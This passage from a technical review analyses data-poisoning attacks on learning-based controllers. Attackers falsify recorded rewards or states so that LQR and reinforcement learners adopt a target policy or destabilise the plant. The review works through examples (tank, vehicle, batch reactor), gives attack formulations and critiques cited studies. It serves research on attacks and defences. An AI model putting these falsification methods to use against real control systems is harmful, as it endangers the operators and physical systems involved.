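Each attack makes the smallest change to the data as measured by one norm. Under the 1-norm, a unit of change counts the same in any record, so the attacker changes only the most influential one. The 2-norm squares each change, which makes large changes count disproportionately, so the attacker spreads the change across records in proportion to their influence. The maximum norm counts only the largest change, so the attacker can change every record by that amount without increasing the norm. If all the records had equal influence, one large change and many small ones with the same total effect would have the same 1-norm.

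The 1-norm suits an attacker who can access only a few records, the 2-norm suits a defender who monitors the total squared deviation, and the maximum norm suits a defender who rejects any entry outside a fixed tolerance. Russo and Proutiere combine a norm limit with a cap on the share of entries that the attacker may change. The cap makes the optimisation harder because the number of changed entries is not a convex function, so they suggest using the 1-norm in place of the count.

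In the vehicle experiment of Ma and colleagues, minimising the 2-norm of the attack gave a value of 0.73, with changes spread over 400 rewards. Minimising the 1-norm gave 5.44, with changes to only 10 rewards. These values are not directly comparable because they use different norms. Each attack is smaller than the other in the norm it minimises. The second attack's 2-norm, for example, is at least 5.44/√10, or 1.72, compared with 0.73 for the first.

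The 1-norm and 2-norm also depend on the length of the record. A change of 0.01 to each of 400 rewards has a 1-norm of 4 and a 2-norm of 0.2. With 1,600 rewards these become 16 and 0.4, while the maximum norm stays at 0.01. Dividing by the norm of the clean data removes most of this effect. By that measure, the 0.73 is a change of about 0.65%.

An attack may also minimise a different quantity from its stated budget. King and colleagues set out to minimise the squared changes to the recorded states, but that problem is too hard to solve directly. Their attacker instead looks for the smallest change to the apparent matrix A that yields the target gain, then generates false states from the altered model. This method may not give the smallest change to the data.

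### How the main studies differ

| Study | Learner | Cost | Fields altered | Attacker knows | Goal | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, 2019 | Batch, certainty-equivalent | Learned from rewards | Rewards | Data and learning method | Target policy | Smallest 1-norm or 2-norm of changes |
| Russo and Proutiere, 2021 | Batch, direct; mainly reference tuning | None in reference tuning | Inputs and outputs | Data and learning method | Higher loss | Norm limit, with optional cap on share of entries |
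| King and colleagues, 2023 | Batch, certainty-equivalent, continuous time | Known to the learner | States | Data and learning method | Target gain | Smallest sum of squared changes |
| Anand, 2025 | Batch, direct | Chosen by the operator in the LQR case | States | A, B and the inputs | Unstable gain or higher cost | Size of a constant bias in the LQR case |
| Digge and colleagues, 2026 | Batch; any method that stabilises the apparent system | None | States | Data | Instability | Shift δ in the apparent A |

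None of the five studies attacks an online learner or plants a hidden trigger. The entries follow each study's own assumptions, since later summaries can misstate them. For example, Digge and colleagues cite Russo and Proutiere's work as an attack framework that assumes knowledge of the system model, but Russo and Proutiere state that their attacker has no knowledge of the plant.

The headline numbers in the first and last rows, an attack cost of 0.73 from Ma and colleagues and a threshold of 2 from Digge and colleagues, cannot be compared. They do not show that poisoning rewards takes about a third of the effort of poisoning states. The 0.73 is in units of reward, so multiplying every cost by ten would raise it to 7.3 without changing the optimal policy. The 2 has no units and does not measure the data. In the tank example, it corresponded to changing one recorded level by 2 cm, which would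 be 20 in a file that uses millimetres, and the consistent version of the same attack changed more levels.

The two numbers also come from attacks with different outcomes. The first attack makes a vehicle stop near the wrong place under a controller that still works, and the second guarantees instability even if the attacker doesn't know the design method. To compare them fairly, a tester would have to run both attacks on one system, with a learner that estimates both the dynamics and the cost from the same file. The tester would then report the relative change to each field, the share of entries altered and the true running cost of the learned controller.

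## Poisoning the rewards

An attacker who can alter only the recorded rewards cannot change the learner's estimates of A and B. The attacker can only corrupt the learner's estimate of the cost function, so the learner optimizes the wrong objective with a correct model of the system. Ma and colleagues presented the standard version of this attack at NeurIPS in 2019.

### The attacker's problem

Their LQR learner fits the function

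xᵀQx + dᵀx + uᵀRu + c

to the recorded costs. The linear term dᵀx lets the cheapest state lie away from zero, and c is a constant. The learner accepts only a positive semidefinite Q, which means that xᵀQx is never negative, and an R whose eigenvalues are all at least a small positive number ε. It then computes the best policy u = Kx + k for the fitted cost.

Write ℓ for the list of true recorded costs, ℓ′ for the altered list, and K† and k† for the target policy. The attacker minimises ‖ℓ′ − ℓ‖ subject to two constraints:

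1. Q, R, d and c are the learner's best fit to ℓ′.
2. K† and k† are the best policy for that fit and the learner's estimates of A and B.

This is a bilevel problem, because each constraint contains an optimisation that the learner carries out. To solve it efficiently, the attacker must replace both inner optimisations with ordinary equations.

### Turning it into a convex problem

The second constraint is the easier one. Multiplying out the inverse in the discounted gain formula gives

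(R + γBᵀXB)K† = −γBᵀXA.

The same formula simplifies the Riccati equation, whose most complicated term becomes +γAᵀXBK†. What remains is

X = γAᵀX(A + BK†) + Q.

As in the earlier tank example, fixing the gain makes both equations linear, because only known matrices multiply the unknowns Q, R and X. The offset adds two more linear equations,

2(R + γBᵀXB)k† = −γBᵀp and p = d + γ(A + BK†)ᵀp,

where p is the linear part of the optimal cost xᵀXx + pᵀx + constant.

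The first constraint is harder to handle because the learner's conditions on Q and R make its fit a semidefinite program. Ma and colleagues therefore replace it with an unconstrained least-squares fit, which can be written as a set of linear equations, and still require the resulting Q and R to meet the conditions. The attacker's problem then contains only linear equations and semidefinite conditions, so it is convex and standard software can find its global optimum.

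Ma and colleagues call the new problem a surrogate, and it is stricter than the original. Suppose an unconstrained fit to some altered tank costs would give Q = −0.1. The real learner cannot go below zero, so it might return Q = 0, which could be exactly what the attacker wants. The surrogate rules out these altered costs because the unconstrained fit breaks the condition on Q. Ma and colleagues warn that its solution may therefore change the costs more than necessary.

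In Ma and colleagues' vehicle experiment, however, the surrogate's smallest attack is no larger than the original problem's when attacks are measured in the 2-norm. The recorded costs have no noise, so an admissible cost function fits them exactly. The learner's constrained fit in effect replaces an altered list of costs with the nearest list that an admissible cost function could have produced. They prove that the lists such functions can produce form a convex set, and moving two points to their nearest points in a convex set never increases the distance between them. The true list is already in the set, so the fitted list is at least as close to it as the altered list was. The attacker can submit the fitted list instead, which yields the same policy and satisfies the surrogate's constraints. This argument does not cover noisy rewards or the 1-norm.

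### Any policy in a table

Ma and colleagues prove that unlimited changes to the rewards can teach a tabular learner any policy. They choose the value of each action first, then find the rewards that produce it. An action's value is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows. They set the value of the target action in every state to ε, which is now any positive margin, and the value of every other action to 0. The rewards are then (1 − γ)ε for target actions and −γε for the rest.

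In their two-state example, staying earns 1 and moving earns 0, so at a discount factor of 0.9 staying has a value of 10 and moving has a value of 9. To teach the learner to move, with a margin of 1, this construction changes the reward for moving to 0.1 and the reward for staying to −0.9. With one record of each state and action, the change has a 2-norm of 2.69. The optimiser finds a smaller change, with a 2-norm of 2, by swapping the two rewards.

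The size of a change to the rewards is a poor guide to its effect. Ma and colleagues compare their attack with reward shaping, a technique that alters rewards to speed up learning without changing the best policy. In the two-state example, shaping lowers all four recorded rewards by 1, a change that also has a 2-norm of 2, but the learner still chooses to stay.

For the tabular case, Ma and colleagues also bound the 2-norm of the reward changes the attack needs. Let Δ be the largest amount by which the best alternative beats the target action in any state, plus the margin. The norm then lies between ½(1 − γ)Δ√n and ½(1 + γ)Δ√N, where n is the smallest number of records for any state-action pair and N is the total number of records. In the example Δ is 2, so the bounds are 0.1 and 3.8. These bounds are loose, but they can be computed from the clean data without solving the attack problem.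 The paper gives no such bounds for the LQR.

Changing a single reward can be enough to redirect a tabular learner. In one of their grid worlds, an agent walks to a terminal cell, where it stays and receives no further reward. The attacker wants it to take a shorter route through two cells that each carry a penalty of 10. The best attack under the 1-norm adds 3.27 to the reward for one action in the terminal cell and changes nothing else. The agent can collect this reward at every later step. At a discount factor of 0.9, these rewards total 32.7 on arrival, so the benefit of arriving sooner outweighs the two penalties.

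An attacker who can teach any policy without a budget may be unable to do so within one. In the two-state example, the attacker needs the rewards for moving to exceed those for staying, on average over the two states. The attacker cannot achieve this if a filter rejects every reward that differs from its true value by more than 0.5.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar limit for online learners. It examines whether an attacker can make the learner follow a target policy in nearly all of T episodes while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than T. The attacker must be able to stop altering rewards once the learner complies, so the target policy's actions must keep their true rewards, and bounded changes to the other rewards must make those actions strictly best in every state the policy visits. Solving a convex program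 shows whether such changes exist. If they don't, the attacker cannot steer even a standard learner with no defences while keeping the growth of the total change slower than T.

Their theorem covers linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a set of features. These include tabular ones as a special case, but the theorem doesn't cover the LQR because it assumes rewards between 0 and 1.

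### Only optimal policies in the LQR

An LQR learner always computes a policy that is optimal for some admissible quadratic cost, so an attacker who changes only the rewards can teach it only such policies. Rudolf Kalman posed the problem of deciding whether a given policy is optimal for some such cost in his 1964 paper "When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?". It started the field of inverse optimal control, which recovers a cost function from observed behaviour.

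The two linear equations for K† can be used to test whether a gain is optimal for some LQR problem. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (Palan, McCauley and colleagues, 2020) describes the undiscounted version, in which software searches for a positive semidefinite X and Q and a positive definite R that satisfy both equations. If no such matrices exist, the gain is not optimal for any LQR problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Linear Quadratic Control is Vulnerable Under Cost Manipulation* (Huang and Zhu, 2022) gives an equivalent kind of check in the frequency domain, for discounted costs and an invertible A.

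For the single tank, the attacker can reach gains between −1 and 0. With more states, the test also excludes whole patterns of behaviour. Take two separate tanks, each with its own pump, so that A and B are both the identity. The first equation then gives

A + BK = (R + γX)⁻¹R,

and the eigenvalues of such a product are always real and between 0 and 1. Now consider a controller that takes the deviations (10, 0) to (0, 5), then to (−2.5, 0), and so on. It is stable and halves the overall deviation at every step. But its eigenvalues are imaginary, so no false rewards can teach it to this learner.

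When a target policy is reachable, more than one cost function produces it. Multiplying Q, R and d by the same positive number leaves the policy unchanged, and Palan and colleagues note that the possible cost functions usually differ by more than this scaling. The attacker can choose among them to reduce the changes it makes to the rewards.

### Four records worked by hand

Suppose the tank's learner has four records, whose (level, input) pairs are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The true weights are Q = R = 1. The learner fits only these two weights and does not discount future costs. The recorded costs are 1, 1, 2 and 2, which have a 2-norm of 3.16. The attacker wants the learner to choose the sluggish controller u = −0.2x instead of u = −0.618x.

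Setting K = −0.2 in the earlier formula Q = K²R/(1 + K) gives Q = 0.05R. Any pair of estimates in this ratio produces the target gain. The obvious attack keeps R at 1 and lowers Q to 0.05, which costs 1.65. It is cheaper to raise R as well. If the estimates change by ΔQ and ΔR, the smallest change to the data has a squared 2-norm of

ΔQ² + ΔR² + 2(ΔQ + ΔR)².

Substituting Q = 0.05R turns this into 3.2075R² − 10.5R + 10, which is smallest at R = 1.637. The attack then costs 1.19.

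| | True | R kept at 1 | Smallest 2-norm | Smallest 1-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at (1, 0) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| Cost at (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.64 | 1 |
| Cost at (1, 1) | 2 | 1.05 | 1.72 | 2 |
| Cost at (1, −1) | 2 | 1.05 | 1.72 | 2 |
| Estimated Q | 1 | 0.05 | 0.082 | 0.081 |
| Estimated R | 1 | 1 | 1.637 | 1.613 |
| 2-norm of change | 0 | 1.65 | 1.19 | 1.53 |
| 1-norm of change | 0 | 2.85 | 2.12 | 1.53 |

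The attack in the last column changes a single record, but the altered cost is negative, which is impossible for a cost of this form. The four costs in that column don't exactly fit any quadratic function of this type, whereas those in the two columns before it do. Huang and Zhu require their attacker's false costs to fit some quadratic function, to make the changes harder to detect. Under the 2-norm with noise-free costs, the smallest attack already meets this requirement. Under the 1-norm, the requirement rules out attacks like the one in the last column.

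The attacker also needs to know the discount factor. If the learner uses γ = 0.9, the target gain requires Q = 0.078R. An attacker who assumed no discounting and set Q = 0.05R would get a gain of −0.157.

The effect of a small falsification on the gain depends on the original value of Q. Raising Q from 1 to 1.01 changes the tank's gain by 0.0017, but raising Q from 0.05 to 0.06 changes the gain by 0.017, ten times as much. Huang and Zhu prove that small changes to the cost parameters change the policy by at most a constant multiple of their size. Their printed constants require every eigenvalue of R to exceed 1, but their own experiment sets R to 0.5 times the identity. Multiplying all the costs by a large enough constant would meet the requirement without affecting the policy.

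### The vehicle experiment

Ma and colleagues test their attack on a simulated vehicle moving in a plane. The state is the vehicle's two-dimensional position and velocity, and the input is a two-dimensional force. The vehicle has a mass of 1 and a friction coefficient of 0.5, and each time step lasts 0.1 seconds. The learner gets 400 records of the vehicle moving under random forces and uses a discount factor of 0.9. It learns a policy that brings the vehicle to rest at the origin when trained on the clean data.

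The attacker wants the vehicle to stop at (0, 1). To ensure that the target policy is reachable, the attacker moves the centre of the true cost function to that point and solves the resulting LQR problem with the learner's estimates of A and B. The policy learned from the altered rewards matches the target to the printed precision, and in simulation the vehicle stops close to (0, 1). The changes to the rewards have a 2-norm of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the rewards themselves.

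In the policies printed by Ma and colleagues, poisoning the rewards moves the point where the controller stops but barely changes how it responds to disturbances. The clean and poisoned gains are almost identical. Their largest entries, −1.31, −1.35, −2.41 and −2.42, are the same in both, and the small remaining entries differ by about 0.00001. Nearly all of the change is in the offset k, which goes from almost zero to (−0.01, 1.35). The force must be zero at rest, and −1.35 × 1 + 1.35 = 0, so the poisoned controller stops at 1 in the second coordinate. These policies support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that slight changes to the rewards can dramatically alter the controller's behaviour.

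Moving the destination requires only a small relative change to the recorded costs if the experiment covers a wide range of levels. Suppose the tank's attacker wants the water to settle at 1 cm. The false cost (x − 1)² + u² differs from the true one by −2x + 1. If the recorded levels are near 10 cm and −10 cm, costs of about 100 change by about 20, or 20%. If they are near 100 cm and −100 cm, costs of about 10,000 change by about 200, or 2%. A wider range doesn't help an attacker change the gain in the same way. In the four-record example, changing the gain requires a change of 38% of the clean norm, and that percentage stays the same when every level and input is multiplied by ten.

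The vehicle's records covered a wide range. Their average cost was 5.2, whereas a vehicle at rest one unit from the origin has a cost of only 0.5. The ratio of 0.73 to 112.94 therefore cannot be used to estimate how much poisoning it would take to teach the vehicle a substantially different gain.

The attacker also has a lot of freedom in this experiment. The cost function has 18 parameters, and the target policy has ten numbers, eight in the gain and two in the offset. Each number imposes one linear equation on the parameters, so the cost functions that lead to the target policy form a space of at least eight dimensions. The optimiser can pick the cost function in that space that is closest to the records.

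The same count probably explains why the sparse, 1-norm version of the attack changes only 10 of the 400 rewards. A 1-norm problem with ten linear equations has a solution that alters at most ten entries, provided the semidefinite conditions don't rule it out. The tank's target gain imposed one equation, and one altered record was enough. If this explanation is right, a sparse attack on 4,000 steps would still need to alter only about ten rewards, although each change would have to be larger.

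### A second vehicle

Huang and Zhu repeated the experiment with a vehicle in three dimensions, again with 400 records and a discount factor of 0.9. Their attacker changed the costs by 2.3% in the 2-norm, and the vehicle stopped near (1, 0, −1) instead of the origin. As before, the target gain is the clean gain, and only the offset changes. The replication strengthens the evidence that an attacker can easily shift the destination, but it provides no further evidence about changing the gain.

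They also solve a version in which the attacker changes the cost parameters directly, and the solution shows how the attacker uses the freedom in the cost function. Simply moving the centre of the cost would require linear terms of −2 and 2. Instead, the optimiser reduces the weights along the line from the origin to the false destination, from 1 to 0.43 for position and from 0.5 to 0.08 for force. It compensates elsewhere so that the gain stays the same, and linear terms of about 0.15 are then enough. (One entry of the printed linear term, −1.6084, must be a misprint for −0.1608, because only the smaller value agrees with the norm of 0.306 that they report.)

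Huang and Zhu use these false parameters against an online learner that repeatedly improves its policy without estimating A and B. The attacker replaces each cost as it arrives, and after about 20 updates the learner's policy is close to the target. Huang and Zhu describe the false costs as staying close to the true ones, which holds near the origin but not at the false destination. With their parameters, a vehicle at rest there has a true cost of 2 and a reported cost of 0.58.

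### Why false rewards alone rarely cause instability

Without discounting, there is a firm limit on what false rewards can do. Suppose the learner's model is correct and its estimate of Q is positive definite, however wrong it may be. The gain and Riccati equations together imply

(A + BK)ᵀX(A + BK) = X − Q − KᵀRK.

Multiplying by the state on both sides shows that, under the controller and without noise, xᵀXx falls by xᵀQx + uᵀRu in each step. Since Q is positive definite, xᵀQx is at least some fixed fraction of xᵀXx, so xᵀXx shrinks geometrically and the state goes to zero. This argument doesn't use the true cost function, so a policy that is optimal for a false cost stabilises the real system just as surely as one that is optimal for the true cost. If the policy has an offset, the same argument applies to the distance from the new resting point.

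Palan and colleagues use this property to help fit controllers to a few noisy demonstrations. They require each controller to be optimal for some quadratic cost. On small random systems, ordinary fitting sometimes produced controllers with infinite cost, while the constrained method never did.

Stability is a weak guarantee, though. With the gain of −0.2, a 10 cm deviation in the tank takes 11 steps to fall below 1 cm, compared with three under the correct gain, and the attacker can slow the return as much as they like by choosing a gain closer to zero. The guarantee also fails if the estimate of Q reaches zero, which the learner of Ma and colleagues allows. With Q = 0, the optimal policy applies no input, so a heat source that drifts by 1% per step would keep drifting.

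Discounting weakens the argument itself. The equation becomes

γ(A + BK)ᵀX(A + BK) = X − Q − KᵀRK,

so after each step xᵀXx falls by the step's cost and is then divided by γ. At γ = 0.9 it can grow whenever the step's cost is less than a tenth of it. Huang and Zhu state that a gain that doesn't stabilise the system cannot be optimal for any positive definite cost. This is correct without discounting, but their problem has a discount factor of 0.9.

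The vehicle in Ma and colleagues' paper provides a counterexample. Consider one coordinate, with position y and velocity v, and suppose the attacker gets the learner to estimate the cost as (v − 0.3y)² + 0.01u². This cost is low when the vehicle moves outward at a speed proportional to its distance from the origin. The optimal policy at γ = 0.9 is about u = 1.78y − 5.25v, and the closed loop has eigenvalues of 1.03 and 0.40, so the vehicle's distance from the origin doubles about every 24 steps. Adding a tiny weight on y² makes Q positive definite and hardly changes the result. This cost function is very different from the true one, so teaching it would probably require much larger changes to the rewards than the published attacks made.

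This effect can also occur in a plant that is stable without a controller. de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Discounted LQR* with two states, in which the uncontrolled system has eigenvalues of 0.97 and −0.97. For discount factors between 0.02 and 0.12, the optimal controller makes it unstable. They also recall that stability is guaranteed when γ is close enough to 1, but the threshold depends on Q and R, which a reward attacker can influence. For the vehicle, replacing 0.3 with a smaller number and lowering the weight on u² gives an unstable optimum at any discount factor below 1, though growth slows as γ approaches 1.

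A learner can test for stability by checking that Q − (1 − γ)X is positive definite, but de Brusse and colleagues show that such conditions can reject many stable controllers. In their example, one condition from earlier work certifies stability only for discount factors of at least 0.97. Their own condition certifies it from 0.30, although the closed loop is stable for all discount factors above 0.12. The learner can determine stability exactly by computing the eigenvalues of A + BK. Changing only the rewards does not affect this check, because the learner estimates A and B from the states and inputs. However, an attacker can falsify the result by changing the recorded states, since the learner would then test the wrong system.

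## Poisoning the recorded states

False rewards leave the learner's model of the plant correct, so without discounting, even a badly misled learner normally stabilises the real system. False states remove this protection because the learner fits A and B to them. It then solves the Riccati equation for the wrong plant and applies the resulting gain to the real one.

### What one false reading changes

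In the tank's two transitions, the true levels were 0, 1 and 0 under inputs of +1 and −1. Suppose an attacker records m instead of the 1 and f instead of the final 0. The first transition then gives B = m, and the second gives f = Am − B, so

A = 1 + f/m.

The middle reading affects both estimates because it is the outcome of one transition and the start of the next. Understating it makes the pump look weak and magnifies the effect of f on A. With m = 0.5 and f = 0.3, the learner estimates A = 1.6 and B = 0.5 and computes a gain of −2.11. The predicted closed-loop factor is 0.54, but the real factor is −1.11, so the level overshoots further at every step, even though the attack changes no reading by more than half a centimetre. An attacker who alters only the final reading has to move it by more than 1.35 cm to make the tank unstable.

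Finding the smallest change of this kind is harder than finding the smallest change to the rewards. The recorded costs entered the learner's fit linearly, but the states also enter through the inverse in S Dᵀ(D Dᵀ)⁻¹, which is where the fraction f/m comes from. The Riccati equation adds a second difficulty. With the gain fixed, it was linear for an attacker who changed only the rewards, but once A is also unknown, it contains AᵀX, a product of two unknowns. The equation is then bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either unknown when the other is fixed, but not in both together.

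Bilinear constraints generally make a problem non-convex, so an optimiser can get stuck at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood. In the tank example, the models that produce a given target gain don't form a convex set. A model with A = 1.449 and B = 2 has the same optimal gain as the true tank, −0.618, but the average of the two models has an optimal gain of −0.631.

### Searching for a small falsification

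King and colleagues consider an attacker who changes the apparent A as little as possible and leaves B alone. They handle the bilinear term with the alternating direction method of multipliers, which updates A with X fixed, then updates X with A fixed, and then raises the penalty on any remaining violation of the equations. The first two steps are convex problems. With a large enough penalty parameter, the method converges to a stationary point, which is not necessarily the smallest attack.

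The paper tests the attack on two simulated systems in continuous time. The first has four states, two inputs and randomly chosen matrices, and the learner adopts almost exactly the gain the attacker wanted. However, the change to A is large. The root sum of squares of its entries is 2.80, compared with 1.43 for A itself, and most of this comes from a single entry that goes from 0.11 to 2.57. The paper gives no figure for how far the recorded states moved.

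King and colleagues report that the poisoned system takes much longer to settle, but unless their printed matrices contain an error, the attack made it unstable. A continuous-time loop is stable when every eigenvalue has a negative real part, and four such eigenvalues always have a positive product. For the real system under the poisoned gain, the product is about −7. One eigenvalue is about +0.7, which would double the state in roughly one unit of time. The same gain does stabilise the falsified model.

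The second test is a car's active suspension, in which a controlled force acts between the body and the wheel. The attacker targets the gain that would suit a spring of 2,000 N/m instead of the real 16,000. The attack needs only slight changes to A, and the poisoned suspension takes slightly longer to come to rest. The learned gain only partly reaches the target. Its first entry moves from −0.31 to −1.70, close to the intended −1.74, but its third moves from 30.5 to only 30.8, short of the intended 32.1.

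Two of the altered entries would also look odd to an engineer. The states include the positions and velocities of the body and the wheel, so these two entries of A only express that velocity is the rate of change of position. Both must equal 1, but in the falsified model they are 1.01 and 1.06.

### Climbing the gradient

Russo and Proutiere pose a more general bilevel problem, in which the attacker may change inputs and outputs within a budget to maximise any measure of damage. Their main victim is virtual reference feedback tuning. If the outputs stay fixed, choosing the input changes is manageable, because the fitted controller depends linearly on the recorded inputs and the attacker's objective is convex in them. This convexity means that the best attack uses the whole input budget. The outputs enter through a matrix inverse, as the states do for a certainty-equivalent learner, and the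 objective is not convex in them. The attack therefore alternates between a near-optimal change to the inputs and gradient steps on the outputs, and it stops at a local optimum.

The test system is a flexible transmission, an established benchmark for digital control, and the dataset contains 512 recorded samples. Russo and Proutiere set the budgets as percentages of the 2-norm of the clean signals and ran 512 simulations for each combination. The table gives the share of simulations that ended with an unstable closed loop.

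| Input signal in the experiment | Input budget | Output budget 1% | 2.3% | 3.7% | 5% | 5.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief step | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Brief step | 20% | 47.1% | 29.7% | 19.8% | 1.76% | 1.56% |
| Random | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Random | 20% | 0% | 1.75% | 54.7% | 84.2% | 88.9% |

In the second row, instability becomes rarer as the output budget grows. An attacker who aimed at instability and found the best attack would never do worse with a larger budget, because it still permits every attack the smaller one did. This attacker instead maximised the learner's fitting loss, which was a poor predictor of stability for the step input. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often an attacker could destabilise the loop by aiming for instability directly.

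With clean inputs, altering the outputs destabilised the loop in at most one run. Russo and Proutiere conclude that strictly checking the input data would do much to protect the learner. This holds for this attack and this method, but not for learners that use a state model, which can be attacked through false states alone. Russo and Proutiere also tried random noise with an input budget of 20%, and it hardly raised the loss. Any test of a poisoning attack should include such a baseline to separate the effect of the attack's design from the effect of its size.

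A targeted version of the attack was designed to make the learner adopt controller parameters three times their normal values. The learned parameters approached the target, but the closed loop's step response barely changed. Its frequency response resembled the target's at low and high frequencies but did not reproduce the target's peak in between. Parameters close to the target are therefore weak evidence that a targeted attack has worked.

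In an appendix, Russo and Proutiere attack a direct data-driven method on a model of a chemical batch reactor with four states and two inputs. The learner minimises the effect of disturbances on the state and puts no weight on control effort. The optimisation therefore chooses the mixing matrix G without using the recorded inputs, which are needed only afterwards to compute the gain as inputs times G. Altering the inputs shifts the gain by exactly the alteration times G, so the inputs are the easy part of the data to attack.

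The attacker tries to increase the product of the closed-loop eigenvalues. This goal is imperfect, since a loop with eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.1 is unstable even though their product is only 0.15. Very small changes to the inputs still destabilised the reactor, and the changes needed were smaller with 50 samples than with 15. The budget limited the change to each entry, so a longer record gave the attacker more entries to alter. For altered states, the paper only mentions preliminary results, without showing them. In these, changes of at most 0.001 also caused instability.

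### Inventing a plant

An attacker can avoid the optimisation by choosing a fake system first and generating the data from it. Anand uses this approach against an operator who wants any stabilising gain. The attacker picks a gain that destabilises the real plant and constructs a fake system that this gain would bring to rest in n steps. The attacker then feeds the operator's inputs to the fake system and replaces the real state readings with the fake system's states.

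For the tank, suppose the attacker picks a gain of −2.5, which gives a real closed-loop factor of −1.5. A fake tank with A = 2.5 and B = 1 would work, since 2.5 − 2.5 = 0, but its levels would grow quickly. A fake tank with A = 0.75 and B = 0.3 also gives zero, since 0.75 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 0, and its levels stay bounded. Anand uses the same scaling to keep the false readings from growing. In his three-state example, the unscaled fake plant is unstable and its state can grow by 64% per step. This growth remains inconspicuous over 16 samples only because the inputs are around 0.0001.

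The weakness of this attack is that it cannot make the operator choose the destabilising gain. Anand states that the program has many solutions and that the attacker can only ensure that this gain is one of them. In his example the program did return it, but an LQR learner with unit weights, given the fake tank with A = 0.75 and B = 0.3, would compute a gain of −0.37 and stabilise the real tank.

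Anand attacks a data-driven LQR learner more simply, by adding a constant to every reading. He draws 100 random systems for each size from two to ten states and adds a bias of 10. The poisoned controllers perform worse than the optimal ones, and the gap is greater for larger systems. All these systems are stable without control, so the experiment does not show how a bias affects an unstable plant.

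One of his observations is surprising at first. With two states, a bias of 100 did no more damage than a bias of 10. The algebra of the direct method explains this. If c is the vector of biases, every recorded transition contains an extra constant term, (I − A)c. The learner's model has no constant, but its program can combine the records so that this term acts like an additional input that costs nothing. The apparent closed loop is

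A + BK + (I − A)cgᵀ,

where the program is free to choose the vector g. If c is ten times as large, a g one tenth as large gives the same result. The program therefore solves the same problem for every non-zero bias, whatever the number of states, as long as the record is varied enough to leave g free.

The harm from the imaginary input depends on the plant. For the water tank, A = 1 and there is no harm, because a constant error does not affect the change in level between steps and the extra term vanishes. If the tank leaked half its deviation at each step (A = 0.5), the program would use the imaginary input to cancel the whole loop and would leave the pump off.

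### Shifting every eigenvalue

Digge and colleagues also choose the apparent system, but they obtain the guarantee that Anand's attack lacks. Their falsified data are consistent with

x(t+1) = (A + δI)x(t) + Bu(t),

where δ is a number that the attacker picks. In the simplest version, the attacker adds δ times the starting state to the outcome of each transition. The theorem holds for any controllable system whose inputs are persistently exciting of order n + 1: if |δ| is at least 2, every gain that stabilises the apparent system destabilises the real one.

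The proof takes three steps. Let K be any gain, and let λ be an eigenvalue of the real closed loop A + BK with eigenvector v. Then

(A + δI + BK)v = (λ + δ)v,

so each apparent eigenvalue is a real one plus δ. If K stabilises the apparent system, then |λ + δ| < 1. The triangle inequality now gives

|λ| = |(λ + δ) − δ| ≥ |δ| − |λ + δ| > 2 − 1 = 1.

All the eigenvalues of the real closed loop therefore lie outside the unit circle, although one would have been enough for instability. The argument doesn't depend on Q, R or the design method, so the attacker doesn't need to know them. It also applies to direct methods, because if G combines the recorded states into the identity matrix, adding δ times those states to the outcomes adds δI to the closed loop that the program evaluates.

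For a single long recording, Digge and colleagues build the consistent version of the attack recursively, starting from the true initial state. At each step, the attacker combines recorded transitions whose inputs cancel. This gives the error that the real plant would have produced from the error accumulated so far, and the attacker then adds δ times the current false state to it.

They also prove that 2 is the smallest shift with this guarantee. For any smaller δ, a designer could place all the apparent eigenvalues at δ/2, which puts the real ones at −δ/2, and both are smaller than 1 in magnitude. With δ = 1.9, a controller with apparent eigenvalues of 0.95 has real ones of −0.95. It stabilises both systems, but a deviation in either shrinks by only 5% per step.

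### The shift applied to the tank

An LQR learner would not choose such a sluggish controller. For the tank with unit weights, an apparent A of 1 + δ leads to these gains:

| δ | Apparent A | Learned gain | Apparent closed loop | Real closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 0.62 | −0.38 | 1.62 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.62 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 2 | −1.62 | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| 1.35 | 2.35 | −2.00 | 0.35 | −1.00 |
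| 2 | 3 | −2.70 | 0.30 | −1.70 |

With δ = 2, deviations in the learned model triple at every step without control, so the learned controller pumps hard. In that model, the pumping would remove 70% of a deviation per step. In the real tank, it turns a level 1 cm too high into one 1.7 cm too low after one step and 2.9 cm too high after two.

Instability begins at δ = 1.351, where the gain passes −2. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient for this learner but not necessary. Changing the weights Q and R doesn't help the learner much. If the apparent A is greater than 1, the LQR keeps the apparent closed loop at or below 1/A, however heavily the engineer weights effort, so any shift above √2 (about 1.41) destabilises the tank for every choice of Q and R. With almost no weight on effort, a shift just above 1 is enough. Shifts below the threshold leave the tank stable but raise its running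 cost.

Digge and colleagues suggest that an attacker who can predict the controller well enough could make smaller changes by shifting only some directions of the state. Suppose there are two separate tanks, and the attacker shifts only the first tank's apparent A, from 1 to 3. An LQR learner with unit weights then applies a gain of −2.70 to the first tank and −0.62 to the second, and the first becomes unstable. The prediction matters because this attack is no longer guaranteed to work against every controller. For example, the gain with rows (−2, 1) and (−0.5, −1), which lets each pump react to both levels, stabilises both the real pair and the apparent pair.

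### Simulations with noise

The theorem assumes noise-free data, so Digge and colleagues also test the attack in simulation. They use the batch reactor, 15 time steps, random inputs between −1 and 1, and δ = −2. The designer computes a stabilising gain with a direct method that doesn't involve a quadratic cost. With noise-free measurements, the program finds a controller under both versions of the attack, but every eigenvalue of the real closed loop lies outside the unit circle.

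They then added random measurement noise of up to 0.05 to each reading. With noise, the apparent system is no longer exactly A + δI, but every real eigenvalue again ended up outside the circle. When they raised the noise in a further experiment, the attacker needed a larger shift to keep all of them outside. Requiring all of them to be outside overstates what an attacker needs, since a single eigenvalue outside the circle already makes the plant unstable.

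### How conspicuous the shift is

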